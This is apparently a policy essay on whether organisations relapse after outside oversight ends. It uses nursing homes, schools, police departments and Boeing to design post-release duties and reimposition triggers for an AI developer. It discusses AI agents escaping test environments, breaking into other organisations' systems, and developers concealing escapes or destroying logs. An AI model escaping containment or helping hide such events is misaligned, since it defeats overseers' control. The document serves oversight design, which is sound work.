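The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that sets standards for US nursing homes, puts some of the worst homes into its Special Focus Facility programme. Inspectors visit these homes at least every six months, about twice as often as other homes. Until 2022, a home could leave the programme after two regular inspections in a row without a serious deficiency, as long as no complaint investigation in between had found one.

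Many homes relapsed. In 2010 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, studied 149 homes that had left the programme between 2005 and 2008 and been inspected since. Half had a new deficiency serious enough to have blocked their release, and 15% had put residents in immediate jeopardy, meaning actual or potential death or serious injury. Officials had also released at least 24 homes, out of 181, that had not met the criteria.

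In 2017, KFF Health News' *Half The Time, Nursing Homes Scrutinized On Safety By Medicare* examined 528 nursing homes that had been released from extra Medicare scrutiny before 2014 and were still open. In the three years before the article, 52% had harmed patients or put them in serious jeopardy. This figure leaves out homes that had closed, and it doesn't show how soon after release the problems began.

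The most detailed follow-up is *CMS's Special Focus Facility Program for Nursing Homes* (2025), by the inspector general of the US health department. Of 495 homes released from the programme between 2013 and 2022, 318 (64%) had a serious deficiency within three years, and 17 did so badly that state officials put them back in. The real share may be higher, because some of the other 177 homes had not yet been out for three years and CMS suspended many inspections early in the pandemic.

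These figures don't show how many homes would have failed if they had stayed in the programme. CMS told KFF Health News that homes in the programme improved more than similar homes outside it. That is a good defence of the programme, but it doesn't show whether CMS released homes too early.

Some homes may have left through luck. Suppose a home never improves and has a 50% chance of passing each inspection. On average it needs six inspections, or three years at two a year, to pass two in a row. It then has an 87.5% chance of failing at least one of the next three, which would look like a relapse even though the home hadn't changed.

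Three years after release, nursing homes that had kept their improvements provided 3.87 hours of nursing per resident per day, compared with 3.56 in homes that had not. The extra nurses may have prevented relapse, or better-run homes may hire more nurses. Either way, a sharp fall in the number of people who review alerts at an AI developer would be a useful early warning of relapse.

CMS tightened its rules in October 2022. Under CMS's *Revisions to the Special Focus Facility (SFF) Program* (2022), each of the two inspections must find no more than 12 deficiencies, none of them serious, and a home can't leave while a serious complaint is pending. CMS also monitors released homes for three years and may penalise those that relapse, or expel them from the federal insurance programmes that fund much of their care. Data from the inspector general (HHS OIG) end too early to test these changes.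 HHS OIG recommended that CMS assess whether its tougher enforcement against released homes works. CMS agreed, but HHS OIG still lists the recommendation as unimplemented.

### Schools

The evidence that release itself causes relapse is strongest for schools. *Brown Fades* (Reardon, Grewal and colleagues, 2012) studied more than 200 medium-sized and large school districts released from desegregation orders between 1991 and 2009. After release, segregation rose gradually in these districts relative to districts still under orders. The rise was larger in the South, in elementary schools, and where segregation had been low before release.

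This comparison would mislead if judges had released the districts that were about to resegregate anyway. *Post Brown vs. the Board of Education* (Lutz, 2005) argued that the timing of release was partly accidental. In Cleveland, the judge who had supervised the case since 1973 died, and his successor quickly ended it. In one part of Alabama, federal judges decided to work through their old cases, and seven districts left supervision in 2002 alone. Accidents like these make it more likely that the released districts were otherwise similar to the rest.

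Lutz also found that segregation rose gradually after release, but by much less than the orders had originally reduced it. Outside the South, more Black students dropped out of school. Lutz measured only short-run effects, so the eventual increase in segregation may have been larger.

Later work suggests a substantial effect. Sean Reardon and the sociologist Ann Owens estimated that school segregation would be about 20% lower if the orders had stayed in place, according to Chalkbeat's *Study finds segregation increasing in large districts* (2024). Charter schools, which are publicly funded but run independently, also spread during this period. *70 years after Brown v. Board of Education* (Spector, 2024) reports that release from the orders and the growth of school choice together accounted for all of the rise in segregation from 2000 to 2019.

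Reardon told Spector that segregation is still lower than it was before the Supreme Court banned it in 1954. CCPR's *New Affiliate Professor Ann Owens Discusses Her Working Paper* (2025) quotes Owens as saying that segregation "goes back to where it was" when desegregation orders expire, which is too strong if she means the level before desegregation.

*The end of court-ordered desegregation and US children's health*, which used the same kind of accidental timing, found that release from court orders was associated with more segregation but also with better mental health among Black children. Studies of relapse should therefore measure harm to people as well as the condition that the order targeted.

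### Police departments

Studies disagree about whether police reforms last. *Examining the Sustainability of Pattern or Practice Police Misconduct Reform* (Chanin, 2015) tracked citizen complaints, use of force and lawsuits for the police departments of Pittsburgh, Washington and Cincinnati. The improvements were clearest during federal oversight, and the departments found them harder to sustain afterwards.

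An earlier, more encouraging study of Pittsburgh, published by the Justice Department's COPS Office, found that the main reforms were still in place after a judge had lifted most of the city's decree. Both findings may be right, because the earlier researchers looked soon after release and a police department can backslide slowly. By 2016, use of force in Pittsburgh had risen and fallen several times, according to the Los Angeles Times (2016).

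The same article describes Los Angeles as a model of reform. Oversight there ended in 2013 after 12 years, but the article cites a Harvard review from 2009, which can't show whether the improvements lasted.

These studies can't isolate the effect of release, because a new police chief or a change in crime could also explain the results. Complaints are particularly hard to interpret, since they may rise because officers behave worse or because residents have started to trust the complaints system. Vanita Gupta, who led the Justice Department's civil rights division under President Obama, acknowledged in a Frontline interview that "there's backsliding" but still thought decrees were the most robust tool available.

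### Boeing

In January 2021, Boeing entered a three-year deferred prosecution agreement over its employees' deception of the FAA about flight-control software on the 737 MAX. The agreement had no independent monitor, so Boeing reported on its own progress. A door plug blew out of a 737 MAX in flight two days before the agreement's term ended.

In May 2024 the Justice Department told a federal judge in Texas that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing disagreed, but later agreed to plead guilty and accept a monitor. In December the judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the deal, partly because of how the monitor would be chosen. In 2025, under a new administration, prosecutors agreed to drop the charge in return for payments and further compliance work. O'Connor dismissed the case that November, although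 he doubted that this served the public interest.

Boeing's breach happened during the agreement, so release can't have caused it. More likely, the company had never made the promised repairs. Prosecutors might have found this out earlier if a monitor had been testing the programme.

The aftermath shows how difficult reimposition (restoring oversight after release because the problem has returned) can be. Prosecutors had already filed the criminal charge and could decide on their own that Boeing had broken its promises. Even so, the dispute lasted another 18 months, and Boeing ended up with a compliance consultant instead of a monitor.

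### Telling the causes apart

| Study design | Example | Can it show that release caused the relapse? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow only the organisations that left | Nursing homes | No, because they might have failed anyway |
| Compare one organisation before, during and after oversight | Police departments | Only weakly, because other things changed too |
| Compare organisations under oversight with similar ones that never were | CMS's defence of its programme | No, because this measures the effect of oversight, not of ending it |
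| Compare released organisations with similar ones still under oversight | School districts | Yes, if the timing of release was largely accidental |
| Choose who leaves by lottery | None of these cases | Yes, if there are enough organisations |

Suppose 64 of 100 nursing homes relapse after release, and 50 of 100 similar homes fail while still in the programme. Release then accounts for only 14 of the 64 failures. Keeping the homes in the programme longer would not have prevented the other 50, so those failures would be a reason to improve the programme or close some homes.

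There are too few frontier AI developers for a study like this, but a court could run a small experiment inside one company. The monitor could stop checking half of the company's research teams, chosen by lottery, while automatic logs continued for every team. If the unchecked teams started to dismiss alerts more quickly, the court would have direct evidence that behaviour depended on the monitor. Teams talk to each other, so the experiment might miss some of the effect.

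Relapse rates from these fields can't predict how often AI developers will relapse. But relapse can be gradual, as it was in the schools, so a single check six months after release would be a poor test. An AI developer may relapse faster than a school district because it can change its models and training methods within weeks.

### What should outlast release

Some light duties should continue for a fixed period after the restrictions end, and the release order has to say so. In *Kokkonen v. Guardian Life* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a federal court that has dismissed a case can enforce the parties' settlement only if it kept that power or made the settlement part of its order. A release order for an AI developer should therefore state which duties survive, for how long, and which court enforces them.

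**Incident reporting** should cover every escape, including harmless ones. SB 53 already requires large developers to report serious incidents to California, but contained escapes give earlier warning. The developer should also report how much of its agents' activity it monitored, because the number of escapes is hard to interpret without that figure.

The developer should preserve its logs for the whole period, including a copy that neither its staff nor its agents can alter. Keeping logs takes few resources compared with a monitor's daily work, and without them an investigator might be unable to tell whether a new failure had the same cause as the old one.

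Staff need a protected way to report concerns to someone outside the company. An engineer may be the first to notice that managers have weakened a rule, long before anything escapes. The former monitor is well placed to receive these reports because they already know the systems and the history. The order should forbid retaliation and let employees share confidential information with the monitor.

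The former monitor should also have a right of re-entry, the power to return for a short inspection without a new lawsuit. The monitor could repeat a few of the staged escapes that the developer passed before release. This right needs limits, since the monitor is paid for each visit. The order could allow two routine visits a year of up to ten working days each, and require the court's permission for more.

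These duties keep some of the oversight in place, so a developer would be partly right to object that it hasn't really been released if a monitor can still walk in. But the duties don't stop it from training or selling anything, and they end on a known date. Three years is a reasonable starting point, mainly because it covers several generations of models. CMS uses the same period, but that isn't evidence that it works.

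### Bringing oversight back

An overseer can restore restrictions automatically when a named event happens, or start again with a fresh lawsuit.

| | Automatic reimposition | Fresh lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Hours or days | Months or years, unless the court grants a preliminary injunction |
| **Fairness** | The company knows the events in advance but may be restricted before it can respond | The company can respond first, while the public bears the risk |
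| **Proof** | The named event happened | The company broke the law and the restrictions are justified |
| **Main weakness** | It can catch a company that is still cured, and gives companies a reason to hide events | The failure can happen again before the court rules |

Lawsuits can be slow. The attack on Hugging Face lasted two and a half days, and California sued OpenAI four months later.

In the best design, the restrictions that address a named event would return quickly after it occurs and last 45 days, the same limit that the FRONTIER Act sets for provisional orders. The developer could ask for a hearing within a week to show that the event never happened. To keep the restrictions longer, the attorney general would have to meet the normal burden of proof and show that the old fault had returned or that a similar one had appeared. This arrangement is fairer if the developer accepted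 it when released from oversight, and a judge may hesitate to impose it otherwise.

#### Choosing the events

The named events should be easy to verify and unlikely to happen to a cured developer. The two sides could argue for months about whether there had been "a serious decline in safety culture", and "any escape" is too broad because a cured developer could well have one.

A developer whose agents escape in 0.015% of test runs is far below the 0.2% target used earlier. At 100 runs a month, it still has about a 16% chance of at least one escape in a year and a 42% chance over three years. A rule that restored oversight after any escape would therefore return almost half of such safe developers to oversight within three years.

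| True escape rate | Chance of at least one escape in a year | Chance of at least three in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015% | 16% | Less than 0.1% |
| 0.2% | 91% | 43% |
| 2% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

If oversight resumes only after three escapes within 12 months, it will almost never resume for the safe developer and will almost always resume for one that has gone back to a 2% rate. This assumes that the runs are independent and that the developer notices every escape. A single escape should be enough to restore oversight if the agent breaks into another organisation's systems, because waiting for two more break-ins would be reckless.

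Oversight should also resume if the developer hides an escape or destroys logs. Otherwise, a developer that has reported two escapes would have a strong reason to hide a third.

#### Mergers and new leaders

A merger can bring in owners who cut safety spending, or let a company leave its safety record behind by taking a new name. Both have happened with nursing homes. HHS OIG found that seven owners had at least 10% of their homes in the programme, compared with 4.1% across all owners. GAO found that 41 homes had left the federal insurance programmes while under special scrutiny, and that homes at 13 of those addresses had since been certified again.

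But a new owner can also fix problems. GAO described one nursing home whose inspection results improved after its latest owners spent millions of dollars on the building and hired a nurse consultant. A merger should therefore trigger an inspection, and restrictions should return only if that inspection finds a serious problem. The duties that remain after release should also bind whoever acquires the developer's models and research teams.

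A change of leadership should prompt a lighter response than renewed restrictions, because a board might keep a reckless chief executive to avoid them. The developer should tell the former monitor when it replaces the people who can stop a risky run. The monitor should then interview their successors, because someone who inherits a safety rule may not know which accident led to it.

#### A large jump in capability

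A much more capable model is the change most likely to defeat safeguards that worked at release. It is also the hardest change to justify as a trigger for renewed oversight, because if every big improvement restored oversight, release might last for only one model.

This objection is right about automatic restrictions and partly right about repeated inspections. Until a law covers every frontier developer, a court could require a few extra checks without making them a permanent licensing requirement.

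The former monitor could keep a copy of the test environment that the developer was using when oversight ended, and run each new model in it. If a new model escaped from the copy much more often than the old one did, the monitor would test it against the developer's current safeguards. The developer would pass if its safeguards had improved as fast as its models. Testing models in the copy measures their ability to escape more directly than their size or general benchmark scores do.

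The court should require this extra testing only for the first two such jumps. If the developer handles both, it has shown twice more that its process can cope with stronger models, and general law should govern later jumps.

#### Adding this to the model clause

Two more paragraphs would complete the clause:

9. **After release.** For three years, the developer must report every escape to the attorney general and the former monitor within 24 hours of discovering it, preserve complete logs, and let any employee contact the former monitor in confidence. The former monitor may make two routine inspections a year, and one more after a merger or after each of the first two large jumps in capability.
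10. **Reimposition.** The restrictions on testing and internet access return for 45 days if an agent gains unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, if three escapes occur within 12 months, or if the developer conceals an escape or destroys logs. The developer may have a hearing within seven days. The court may extend the restrictions only if the attorney general proves that the original fault, or a similar one, is present.
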